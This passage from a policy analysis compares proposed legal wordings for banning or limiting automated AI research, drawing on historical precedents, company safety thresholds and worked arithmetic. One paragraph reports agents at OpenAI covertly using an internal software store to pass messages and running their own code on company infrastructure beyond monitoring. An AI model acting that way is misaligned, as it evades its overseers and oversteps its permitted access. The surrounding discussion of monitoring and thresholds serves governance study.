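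Applying either definition also requires predicting what the research would do, which can be difficult. Google researchers, for example, introduced the transformer in 2017 in a paper mainly about machine translation. An official applying the agreement that year might well have classified the project as research on a specific application, which the agreement encourages. The book's wording would have covered the transformer because it made training more efficient, but the official could not have known this before the experiments worked.

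Read literally, the rule on training methods covers only improvements, so a laboratory that tried for a year to find one and failed might not have done any restricted research. A drafter could avoid this by forbidding work that is intended or reasonably likely to produce an improvement. ControlAI's draft similarly refers to activities "designed to" develop superintelligence.

Both texts require each country to set up a secure system for reporting and containing accidental discoveries. The research articles don't grant immunity to someone who reports her own discovery, and their protections for whistle-blowers mainly concern violations and serious dangers. Without immunity, a researcher who accidentally discovered a much better training method might say nothing or publish it anonymously.

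### The cost to open science

Once the Research Controls division classifies a topic as banned, governments must also stop people from funding it, supervising it, teaching it, publishing it or helping others collaborate on it. The list is meant to keep anyone from avoiding the ban by splitting a project between countries. But it would also affect people who never use a large computer. A professor might have to remove a lecture from her course, and a journal might need legal advice before sending a paper to reviewers.

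Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They hope their restrictions will do negligible damage outside AI, but accept that they may have to be fairly broad within the field. The agreement exempts medicine, materials science and similar applications, which makes this hope more plausible than it was for the book's treaty. But many applied fields borrow their methods from general AI research. A hospital could keep improving its X-ray software, but might be limited to the training methods that existed when the ban began.

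Secrecy would also make the rule harder to correct. Scientists usually discover that a danger has been exaggerated when they publish evidence and argue about it. If officials banned a topic by mistake, the people best placed to show this might be unable to publish their experiments. It would help if individual researchers could appeal to independent scientists with access to restricted work, but neither text provides for this.

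### What the precedents show

The authors defend the research ban with examples from nuclear secrecy, export controls and biology. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given while the drafts were still in progress, Scher (2025) said that banning AI research was "only a little crazy" because governments had restricted other research before. He did not claim that the earlier cases made a ban normal or easy.

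The closest precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about designing nuclear weapons secret by default, even if private citizens came up with it themselves. This doctrine is known as "born secret". The Act shows that a democracy has claimed the power to restrict an idea from the moment someone has it, and that a specialist agency can decide from day to day what the restrictions cover. It doesn't establish that this power is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an account of how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

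US controls on cryptography are a more discouraging example. Until 1996, the government treated encryption as a military technology and restricted its export. People often cite the court case that followed, *Bernstein v. United States*, to argue that computer code is protected speech, but Scher points out that it never reached the Supreme Court and is a weak precedent. Cryptography resembles AI in that private companies wanted it and anyone could copy it. Strong encryption is now in every phone, which suggests that such controls may delay a technology but not hold it back for decades.

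Scher and colleagues also cite the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, under which the US government can forbid inventors to disclose or use their inventions. Officials have issued hundreds of secrecy orders for patents related to cryptography. But they issue an order after an inventor applies for a patent, so the Act gives them no general way to find work that inventors never submit. AI companies can keep a training method secret without patenting it.

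Biology offers two examples of restraint in dangerous research. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, researchers agreed on voluntary guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms, which ruled out certain experiments with highly dangerous microbes. The guidelines were meant to let the field continue safely, so Asilomar is better evidence for banning particular experiments than for halting a whole field. In 2014, the United States paused some work on making viruses more dangerous, but, as Scher notes, the pause applied to government funding. A similar measure would barely affect companies that pay for their own AI research.

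The conventions on biological and chemical weapons forbid weapons but leave most of biology and chemistry legal, so they are limited precedents for a ban on AI research. A similar line is harder to draw for AI because, as Scher observes, a more powerful general system is both more useful and more dangerous. People also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas most accept that nerve gas is dangerous.

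The 1963 treaty on nuclear tests, a precedent in the agreement's commentary, counts against the proposed ban. It left out underground explosions because other countries could not reliably detect them. Governments that would not give up tests without being able to verify that others had stopped may be even less willing to give up research.

### Watching the researchers

Banning research by topic closes several of the loopholes in a ban on research done by AI. Developers can't avoid the ban by copying an AI's suggestions by hand, dividing the work so that no AI has a major role, or having an employee approve every experiment without reading it, because the topic stays the same. The ban also covers progress made entirely by people, which ControlAI's condition and the Beijing red line do not restrict. However, it requires governments to know what researchers are working on.

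Each country would set up an agency to keep in contact with people in neighbouring fields, tell them what is restricted, and punish violations. Penalties would have to be proportionate and strong enough to deter. In a footnote, the authors suggest that governments might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

International inspectors could interview people who used to do restricted research, and auditors could work permanently inside companies. The book's treaty would also allow monitoring of researchers' "employment status and whereabouts". The agreement drops "whereabouts", which is considerably less intrusive because an agency can learn where someone works without tracking her movements. It also has the United States and China conduct the interviews instead of an international agency, and lets the researcher's own government sit in to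 prevent misconduct. Her government's presence may protect her from foreign officials, but it could also discourage her from reporting a secret project that government runs.

The authors compare this monitoring to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. The center is a good precedent for paying people to do other work, which Scher and colleagues also recommend, but a poor one for monitoring people who have refused the offer.

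How practical these restrictions are depends on how many people inspectors have to watch. The authors estimate, from the contributors that companies list on major models, that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. The main AI conferences attract about 70,000 people, the largest hardware companies have around a million employees, and tens of millions of people may know the basics of AI. An agency could plausibly interview 5,000 people a year, but not everyone able to try a new training method on a rented chip, so a broad definition of restricted research is much harder to enforce.

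The agreement adds a whitelist of approved training methods, which the book's treaty lacks. Any run above 10²² operations may use only methods on the list, and American and Chinese inspectors must approve the code before training starts. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had done restricted research. Spotting one should be easier than finding out what people are thinking about, but the whitelist applies only above the threshold. Researchers usually try out new ideas on small models, so a team could develop a method in secret and reveal it only when ready to break the agreement openly.

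If inspectors suspected a secret laboratory, the book's treaty would let a majority of the council order an inspection. Scher and colleagues' agreement requires consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Both countries could still use their intelligence services, and both texts offer asylum to whistle-blowers. As a last resort, both texts would allow cyberattacks or military strikes to stop an attempt to build superintelligence, and they list breaches of the research article among the possible grounds. But they presume an intention to build superintelligence only when someone breaks the training limits without authorisation. To use force over research alone, a state would need credible evidence of that intention, and an unpublished paper on training efficiency would be weak evidence.

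The authors admit that governments could abuse the power to track researchers and monitor training. They argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. If they are right, some risk of abuse is justified, but not every power in the drafts is. For example, governments could punish banned work without restricting what professors teach. The authors propose narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control, but a legislator who accepted the case for a ban would still need to write those safeguards into law.

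Scher considers verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points, and calls his list of methods a "kitchen sink approach" that he is not sure will work. He was more hopeful about tracking people, provided that people still did most of the research. The agreement's commentary relied on a similar assumption in August 2025, when its authors thought that existing AIs did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing superintelligence just by running. That assumption looks weaker now that Claude, by Anthropic's own measure, leads about a quarter of the company's AI R&D. To enforce the ban against AIs that do research, inspectors would have to monitor what people ask finished models to do, which the authors describe as more invasive than monitoring training. Inspectors would also need to distinguish a model helping a student with a gradient descent exercise from one looking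 for a better algorithm.

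## Drawing the line at a measured speed or share of automation

MIRI's research ban depends on inspectors being able to tell what a project is about. A trigger threshold, meaning a measured value at which a duty or ban begins to apply, avoids the need for that judgment. Research of any kind stays legal until a measurement, such as the share of the work that AI systems do or the speed at which models improve, passes a set value. AI companies already use thresholds like these for automated AI research to decide when to strengthen their safeguards. A legislator who copied one into a ban would attach a much heavier consequence to it.

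### The laboratories' thresholds

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and automated AI R&D was among the dangers they covered most often. The most detailed wording is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Its threshold covers systems that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. For AI R&D, Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if either of these tests is positive:

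- Substitution: its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at a cost within a factor of five.
- Acceleration: Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities", and it is plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering".

The doubling has to hold against both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

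A footnote explains what doubling means. Suppose a developer normally uses three times as much computing power each year as the year before, and better algorithms make each operation three times as useful. The normal yearly "effective scaleup" is then 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the pace means making two normal years of progress in one, for a scaleup of 9² = 81. If B is the normal yearly scaleup and S is this year's, the pace is ln S / ln B. A year with a scaleup of 40 has a pace of about 1.7, which is below the threshold of 2 even though 40 is more than four times 9. If computing power still grows threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold to reach 81, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one (3³ = 27).

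OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for "AI Self-improvement". A model reaches the High level if its effect is like "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers had in 2024. The Critical level is "fully automated AI R&D". OpenAI recognises it either early, by a superhuman research-scientist agent, or late, by a model that causes a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" and does so "sustainably for several months".

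OpenAI's late sign requires a fivefold acceleration, while Anthropic requires a twofold one. The companies measure different quantities, but if both used Anthropic's measure and the ninefold yearly scaleup in its example, five years of progress in one year would be a scaleup of 9⁵, or about 59,000, compared with 81 for two years of progress.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.0 of its framework, quoted in *Common Elements*, defines them as levels at which a model without safeguards may pose "heightened risk of severe harm". One set of levels concerns machine learning R&D. An earlier version, quoted by Clymer and colleagues, describes the danger as misuse of "models capable of accelerating the rate of AI progress", which could let other people obtain powerful models unsafely.

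None of the three companies bans automated research at these levels. If Anthropic crossed its threshold, it would keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, take on ambitious security projects, test its models' behaviour systematically and publish the results with outside review. It promises to delay development only in particular competitive situations, for example if it had a clear lead and could not make a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level.

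OpenAI comes closer to a ban, because at the Critical level it would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. It uses the same words for cybersecurity, and has had to apply them there. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that its Astra model might have Critical cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for models it meant to release. The largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold, but some Astra training continued under stricter security. On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* that the model had crossed the threshold, and set out safeguards for releasing it. OpenAI did slow its work, which it says was expensive, but the slowdown was partial and OpenAI decided for itself when each piece of work was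 safe to resume.

The frameworks are becoming less voluntary. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework with thresholds for catastrophic risk and to comply with it. A developer in California still chooses its own threshold, but may break the law by ignoring it. The European Union's code of practice requires a developer's risk tiers to be measurable, and at least one to lie above what the model can already do.

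### Bare minimum mitigations

Clymer and colleagues wrote their April 2025 paper after a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries. They wanted to determine what developers should have in place before AI does most of the research, and they proposed two thresholds as deadlines.

Developers reach Threshold One when AI agents automate most internal research and engineering. Under the paper's test, a laboratory has crossed the threshold if giving up its agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. Suppose a laboratory produces 100 units of research a month, but would produce 70 without agents and 60 after the layoffs. It has not crossed the threshold, because giving up the agents would reduce output by 30 units and the layoffs would reduce it by 40. If a year later it would produce only 50 units without agents and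 the other figures are unchanged, it has crossed the threshold.

No laboratory will run either experiment, so its managers would have to guess the results. Their guess would also depend on how long the laboratory has to adjust. Engineers who have stopped writing code themselves might get little done in their first week without agents and much more by the third month. A company that wanted to stay below the threshold could base its estimate on laying off its best people.

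Developers reach Threshold Two when agents can improve to catastrophic capabilities quickly, for instance within a year. The agents must be able to do this with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training, and with help from no more than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. "Catastrophic" means enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. This threshold is a forecast about something that may never happen, and the paper proposes no metric for it. The paper calls both thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", so anyone who wrote them into a ban would have to add a way to measure them.

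The paper's four recommendations would let automation continue. Before Threshold One, developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, and should be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power. Before Threshold Two, they should quickly tell their governments about catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research, and protect their software from theft by people or AI. The condition that developers understand these details is stricter than the Beijing red line, which requires approval.

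Events in 2026 supported the recommendation about misuse of computing power. Clark recounts in *Import AI 468* that in OpenAI's July incident, the agents used an internal software store as a message board and eventually ran their own code on the company's infrastructure. The incident wasn't a case of self-improvement, but OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. Its new system checks a model's internal activity with every token (a word or part of a word) the model produces. If staff cannot rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes of an alert, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring an activity adds roughly 20% to its computing cost.

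Clymer and colleagues warned that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. OpenAI expanded its monitoring within weeks, but only after the agents had escaped.

### A quarter of the work without twice the speed

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, the best-known measurement of a share, is the source of the 26% figure for work that Claude "leads". That figure is for August 2026, up from under 1% in February, and is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In September the company also reported no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. Simple arithmetic shows how both findings can be true, though they seem to conflict.

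Suppose all the research takes one unit of time, and AI makes a share s of it run k times faster. The rest still takes 1 − s, and the accelerated part now takes s/k. The whole therefore runs

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times faster. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. With s = 0.26 and k = 10, the result is about 1.3. Even if Claude did its share instantly, the result would be only 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, because the remaining 74% would take as long as before.

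The table shows the same calculation for other shares, with k = 10 throughout. The figures are illustrations, not estimates of any company's pace. The last column uses Anthropic's example, in which computing power and algorithms contribute equally to progress. If computing power grows as before and algorithms improve v times as fast, the overall pace is (1 + v)/2.

| Share of research that AI speeds up tenfold | Speed of research | Overall pace of AI progress |
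|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 | 1.15 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 75% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 2.3 |

On these assumptions, a law that applied once AI led a quarter of the research would already cover Anthropic, while one that applied once the pace of progress doubled would not cover it until AI handled about three quarters of the research. The last column is a high estimate of AI's effect, because it assumes that faster research turns fully into better algorithms, and slow experiments might limit those gains.

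A laboratory could also automate most of its research without speeding up much. If AI did 80% of the research but only 1.5 times as fast as people, the research as a whole would go less than 1.4 times as fast as before. A share threshold would stop such a laboratory, which might suit a drafter who worries about people losing control of the research but not one who worries about an intelligence explosion.

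Conversely, a few good ideas from AI systems can speed up research more than automating a large share of the work. The fourfold saving in computing power that Tom Brown of Anthropic describes would raise a year's scaleup from 9 to 36, a pace of about 1.6. Two such discoveries would raise it to 144, a pace of nearly 2.3. If AI systems made both discoveries but led only 5% of a laboratory's research, the laboratory would pass a twofold speed threshold while remaining far below any likely share threshold.

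The calculation also assumes that AI doesn't help with the remaining work, but at Anthropic, Claude helps with much of the research that people lead. If that help made the other 74% run 1.5 times faster, the research as a whole would run about 1.9 times faster with the index still at 26%. The index alone is therefore a poor measure of speed. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled. If that is right, the tasks that Claude leads probably account for only part of the change, with the rest coming from its help elsewhere, from more chips and staff, or from unusually good ideas.

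A law that set a threshold for the share of work automated would also have to define that share. The formula requires the automated work's share of the time that all the work would have taken without AI. Counting tasks gives a different share, which a laboratory could lower by splitting one large human-led project into fifty tasks.

### What governments and companies would measure

In August 2026, members of the US House of Representatives from both parties proposed a bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) track self-improving AI, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* (2026). The bill would give federal evaluators a better view of how well frontier models can carry out AI R&D autonomously.

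The bill would therefore measure a model's ability rather than speed or the share of automation. That could give the earliest warning if evaluators can test models before release. Clymer and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that the American and British institutes tested models only before external deployment and could not track those that companies used internally.

NIST's result would depend heavily on how it tests. PostTrainBench, a benchmark introduced in March 2026, gives an AI system an open-weight model and scores how much the system can improve it in ten hours on one chip. Clark reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 34.1% by itself and 44.7% when the start-up Intology ran it inside Locus, its research software. The benchmark's developers checked the result. The human baseline is 51.1%. If a law set its limit at 40%, the same model would be legal or illegal depending on the software around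 it. On a variant of the benchmark with much more computing power, Locus reached 51.6%. The statute, or NIST, would have to specify the tools, the hours and the number of chips as well as the score, and update all of them as better tools appeared.

The House bill would gather information and leave any limit to later laws. The Institute for Progress, which prefers preparation to broad bans, takes a similar position. Anthropic co-founder Clark quotes the seven categories of the institute's 23 recommendations, which include more transparency about automated AI R&D, a government better able to understand it, technology for verifying what developers do, and options for international cooperation. These would all help enforce a threshold, but none of the categories sets one. The institute also wants to extend the American lead in AI to give the United States more time to manage the risks. That aim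 would be difficult to combine with a limit that applied to American companies first.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and for independent evaluators inside AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly backed him, but the companies had not agreed on basic standards for the evaluators' work, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). Companies that promise to slow down need an agreed measure of pace, and Anthropic had revised its own definition of a doubled pace twice that year.

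Even a good shared measure may not be enough to make rivals stop early. Clark summarises *Racing to Ruin*, a model by researchers at MIT and Columbia of two firms developing a technology that could end in disaster for both. If each can monitor the other precisely, both eventually stop, but each would rather wait until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. When the firms trust each other only moderately, somewhat faster monitoring can make an early stop less likely, because each firm loses less by waiting for confirmation. A legal threshold that bound both firms at once would remove this problem if both trusted the measurement.

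OpenAI also proposed international technical standards that September. According to InfoCom, these would include shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement and rules on human oversight that would trigger an immediate review. OpenAI does not intend the standards as a system for licensing or approving models, and national governments would decide whether to make them law. So a measurement above the agreed value would start a review, but what happened next would vary by country. In its post, quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company also opposes "fully autonomous" self-improvement until it is safe.

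By 1 December OpenAI was proposing limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported, hours after Amodei had presented legislative proposals on the pace of development. Each time a company's models were about to pass a set limit, it would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI would base the limits mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th token of a text with n tokens, its perplexity is

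exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to one half lowers the perplexity to 2.

Perplexity appeals to regulators because it is a single number that usually falls as models improve, and developers can calculate it during training. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A laboratory could therefore make its model much more capable without getting closer to the limit. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other evaluations, which could catch some of these gains. It has published its own models' scores as a contribution to a common measure, but the scores are based on the company's internal code and outsiders cannot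 verify them.

### Self-measurement, baselines and late warnings

In nearly all these schemes, the developer measures itself. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, points out that OpenAI used external evaluators for every danger tracked in GPT-5.5's safety document except self-improvement.

Anthropic's rules on outside review are partly circular. Anthropic must have its Risk Reports reviewed externally if they are heavily redacted and cover a model that has crossed the threshold for automated R&D. But Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed it, so the rules don't require outside review of the most important decision, a finding that a model is still some way from the threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can request a review at any time, and METR's heavily redacted assessment provided some outside scrutiny.

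A legal ban would also change companies' incentives. At present a high automation score may impress investors and does the company little harm. If the same score could get its research shut down, the company would have a strong reason to classify doubtful tasks as human-led. The figures companies publish today are therefore a poor guide to what they would report under a ban. A law could require them to keep raw logs and have an independent body calculate the score.

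The choice of baseline can also decide the result. In February 2026, Anthropic's test was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", according to its page of updates (Anthropic, 2026). Readers noticed that this could refer to either AI progress or researchers' productivity, and in April the company specified that it meant AI progress. By July, it had replaced the fixed years with a comparison to the expected rate of progress and the fastest sustained rate.

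Suppose a capability index rose by 10 points a year in 2018–2022, by 15 in 2023–2024, and by 24 this year. The pace has more than doubled since the early period, but it is only 1.6 times the fastest earlier rate, so it hasn't crossed a threshold set at double that rate. Anthropic uses the fastest earlier rate, which avoids false alarms but makes the threshold harder to reach. OpenAI's fixed comparison with 2024 is simpler and harder to adjust later, but OpenAI doesn't define a "generational" improvement or say how to recognise an equivalent one.

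People who agree that progress has doubled may still disagree about why. If computing power grows 27-fold in a year instead of threefold, the scaleup is 81 even if algorithms improve no faster than before. Anthropic would not count this, since the cause is more chips. But if the company paid for the chips by selling an AI programmer, or if AI systems designed them, whether automation of research caused the doubling is partly a matter of definition. Anthropic requires only that the connection be *plausible*, which is sensible for a rule that triggers precautions, but a prosecutor would need to prove the connection.

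The July revision dealt with a harder case, in which ideas are getting harder to find and the pace of progress would fall by half without AI tools but stays constant with them. AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would otherwise have been, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might simply continue and the test is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. That choice is reasonable for its purpose, but a legislator who wanted to keep people in charge of AI research might choose differently, because the laboratory in this example depends on AI for half its progress. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

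Finally, the warning may come too late. OpenAI's late sign of Critical self-improvement requires a fivefold pace of progress for "several months". According to the forum post, about three years of progress could accumulate before that sign is met. This is correct if "several" means seven (7 × 5 = 35 months), but if it means three, the figure is 15 months. OpenAI's early sign, a superhuman research scientist, could give more notice, but there is no standard test for one.

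The post instead proposes halting development when a model reaches a time horizon of two months on METR's scale. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. An independent body would measure this. The rule could take effect before progress accelerated, and nobody would have to decide what had caused the acceleration. But the body would need many tasks that each take a person about two months, and timing one person on each of 50 such tasks would take more than eight years of labour. A model might also complete long programming tasks without being good at choosing research directions.

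Anthropic's test covers a doubling that the company *expects* as well as one it observes, so in principle the company can act early. But expectations are easy to dispute. When Anthropic cleared Claude Opus 4.6 under an older version of the threshold in February 2026, it said that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. A developer that waits for firm evidence risks acting late. If the pace of progress doubled every six months and took six months to measure, it would have quadrupled by the time the developer learned that it had doubled.

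One remedy is to start smaller duties earlier. Anthropic suggests that lower or easier thresholds with milder safeguards may be sensible. A law could require a report to the government at 1.3 times the normal pace, independent evaluators at 1.6, and a halt at 2. It would also have to specify which estimate counts, because METR's range for Anthropic, from 1.1 to 2.9, includes all three thresholds.

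## Testing the wordings on the same cases

The table below applies five wordings to eight cases, which range from a corrected typo to a training method that people find without help from AI. The wordings are the American bill's definition of superintelligence, the major-role test, the Beijing red line, the agreement's limits on research, and a halt once automation has doubled the pace of progress. The halt is based on Anthropic's threshold, but Anthropic does not use that threshold as a ban.

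The American bill needs two columns because it bans more than the systems that meet its definition of superintelligence. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill as introduced also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive people or to modify their own functions. Teknofilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno* (2026) gives a longer list that includes autonomous self-improvement and substantially speeding up AI research. Self-improvement is therefore a ground for prohibition under the bill, though an earlier account described it as only a warning sign. Both lists are journalists' paraphrases, so the verdicts in the precursor column are provisional.

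The table is based on the assumptions that none of the systems is superintelligent and that people start every training run except those in the agents' experiments. We also assume that nobody approves the model's changes to its own tools, and that the method people find on their own cuts the computation needed by a factor of four. "Unclear" marks cases that the wording does not settle.

| Case | Sanders and Casar: definition | Same bill: precursor list | *A Narrow Path*: major role | IDAIS: Beijing red line | Scher and colleagues: restricted research | Twofold speed |
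|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant fixes a typo in training code | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A model writes most of the code and engineers review it | Allowed | Unclear | Forbidden | Allowed | Unclear | Unclear |
| A model generates or grades its successor's training data | Allowed | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed | Unclear | Unclear |
| A hand-written program searches for better settings | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear |
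| Agents design and run experiments that a person approves in bulk | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| A model speeds up the chips or code used for training | Allowed | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed | Chips forbidden, code unclear | Unclear |
| A model writes better tools around itself, with its weights unchanged | Allowed | Unclear | Unclear | Forbidden | Unclear | Unclear |
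| People alone find a better training method | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |

### Why the verdicts differ

The American definition allows everything in the table because it describes a kind of system that none of these systems fits. The bill's temporary pause is much stricter. Until the new department sets its rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a model above 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). People could therefore legally discover a better training method but not try it on a model of that size.

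Under the precursor list, whether a model is banned depends on its abilities, not the task it is doing. If Claude can substantially speed up AI research, the ban applies even when it is correcting a typo, although a spelling checker could legally make the same correction. Agents that can design and run experiments by themselves most clearly have a forbidden ability. The search program is harder to classify. If the bill uses the definition of AI already in US law, a program that recommends settings may count as an AI system, and a good one does speed up research. Casar's own description is narrower. Common Dreams explains the "recursive self-improvement" he wants to stop as models building more advanced versions of themselves "without human input", which would leave out work that engineers review.

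The major-role test allows fixing the typo, which ControlAI gave as an example of permitted help. It forbids writing most of the code, which goes far beyond the "trivial functions" that ControlAI also permits. If the rule covers only helpers that are found systems, it allows the hand-written search program, which is not one.

The Beijing red line forbids AI systems to improve themselves without explicit human approval and assistance. This is lenient wherever a person starts the training run. A model could write nearly all of its successor's code without breaking the rule if engineers approved the work and helped with it. Bulk approval of agents' experiments is explicit, but it is hard to call it assistance. The red line is also the only wording that clearly forbids a model to improve its own tools, because an agent that saves a list of useful commands for its next task has improved itself,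 in the ordinary sense, without asking anyone.

Under the research restrictions, whether code is allowed depends on what it does. A model may translate an established training method into a new programming language, but neither a model nor an engineer may write a much more efficient method. Fixing a typo or tuning the settings of one run would rarely bring a gain large enough to matter.

The speed threshold leaves most cases unclear because no single piece of work determines a laboratory's pace. Even the search program might count towards the threshold, because Anthropic's test is whether "automation of research and/or engineering" caused the doubling, and a hand-written program also automates engineering.

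### Training on what a model has written

Laboratories have used AI to grade training data for years. Anthropic's December 2022 paper *Constitutional AI* described one way to do this, with the aim of training a chatbot to avoid harmful answers without paying people to label thousands of them.

The researchers first had a chatbot answer harmful requests, criticise its own answers against a written principle, and rewrite them. They then trained the chatbot on the rewritten answers. Next, the chatbot produced pairs of answers, and an AI judged which answer in each pair fitted a principle better. The researchers used these judgements to train a preference model, which predicts how highly the judge would rate an answer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to produce answers with high predicted ratings. People wrote the principles and still judged helpfulness, but they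 labelled no answers as harmful or harmless.

A drafter who counts labels would conclude that AI had a major role in this training, while one who asks who set the standard would conclude that its role was minor. The Beijing red line allows the method because people designed and ran it, even though nobody had to read most of the examples.

Training data can also transfer one model's abilities to another. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used its R1 model to prepare about 800,000 examples, most of them step-by-step solutions to problems, and trained several smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on them. The smaller models became much better at mathematics and programming but were still weaker than R1, so the Beijing extension to new systems "of similar or greater abilities" would not cover them.

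Limits on computing power miss this kind of training too. A common estimate for the number of operations is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, 800,000 of them would contain 4 billion tokens. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on them once takes about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.7 × 10²¹ operations. Three passes would take about 5 × 10²¹, a twentieth of what the MIRI agreement allows for further training of an existing model. R1 itself took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations, by the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. Their agreement would forbid a new run of that size, but the American pause would not.

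A rule aimed at AI-made data therefore has to cover the data directly. It could require developers to record which model wrote or graded each dataset, who chose the grading rule, and which models they trained on it. Developers would already have most of this information. The records would be much less reliable for text collected from the web, where nobody can be sure which text a model wrote.

### Faster code and chips

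Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is a documented example of an AI system that speeds up the training of the models it runs on. An engineer gives it a program to improve and an automatic way to score the results. Google's Gemini models propose changes to the program, and AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new version. It keeps promising versions and includes some of them in its next prompts to Gemini. People choose the problem and the scoring rule, but not the individual changes.

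DeepMind's white paper on AlphaEvolve describes several improvements the system made to Google's infrastructure. It found a way to schedule jobs that recovers, on average, 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. It made an important piece of matrix-multiplication code 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also simplified a circuit in a forthcoming version of Google's AI chip, and the chip's designers checked that the circuit still worked correctly.

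These are gains in efficiency, and they are small. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, progress multiplies effective computing power by nine. A 1% cut in training time multiplies it by 1/0.99, or about 1.01. The share of a normal year's progress is

ln(1/0.99) / ln 9 ≈ 0.0046

which is less than two days. The white paper itself called the gains moderate and put the feedback loop, from a discovery to a better AlphaEvolve, at months.

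Under the major-role test, the answer depends on whether an inspector looks at the change or at the finished model. AlphaEvolve played the main role in producing the faster code, but the code contributed very little to Gemini. The MIRI agreement would allow the code, because a 1% saving in training is not "dramatic". It would probably restrict the circuit, however small the benefit, because its items on chips have no such qualifier.

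AlphaEvolve is also used for work unrelated to AI. In November 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao and three co-authors reported testing it on 67 mathematical problems, and Google began offering it to selected cloud customers the next month. A ban on developing systems able to improve AI would take the tool from all of these users. A ban on the act of improving AI would let them keep it, but Google would need to know whether a customer's program was part of a training system, which many customers would consider a trade secret.

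### Safety research by agents

Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, agents that designed experiments on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, are a good test case for a safety exemption.

OpenAI researchers introduced the usual score for this problem in their 2023 paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Let W be the accuracy of the weak supervisor, S the accuracy of the strong model when it trains on correct answers, and T its accuracy when it trains on the supervisor's answers, mistakes included. The share of the gap that the training recovers is

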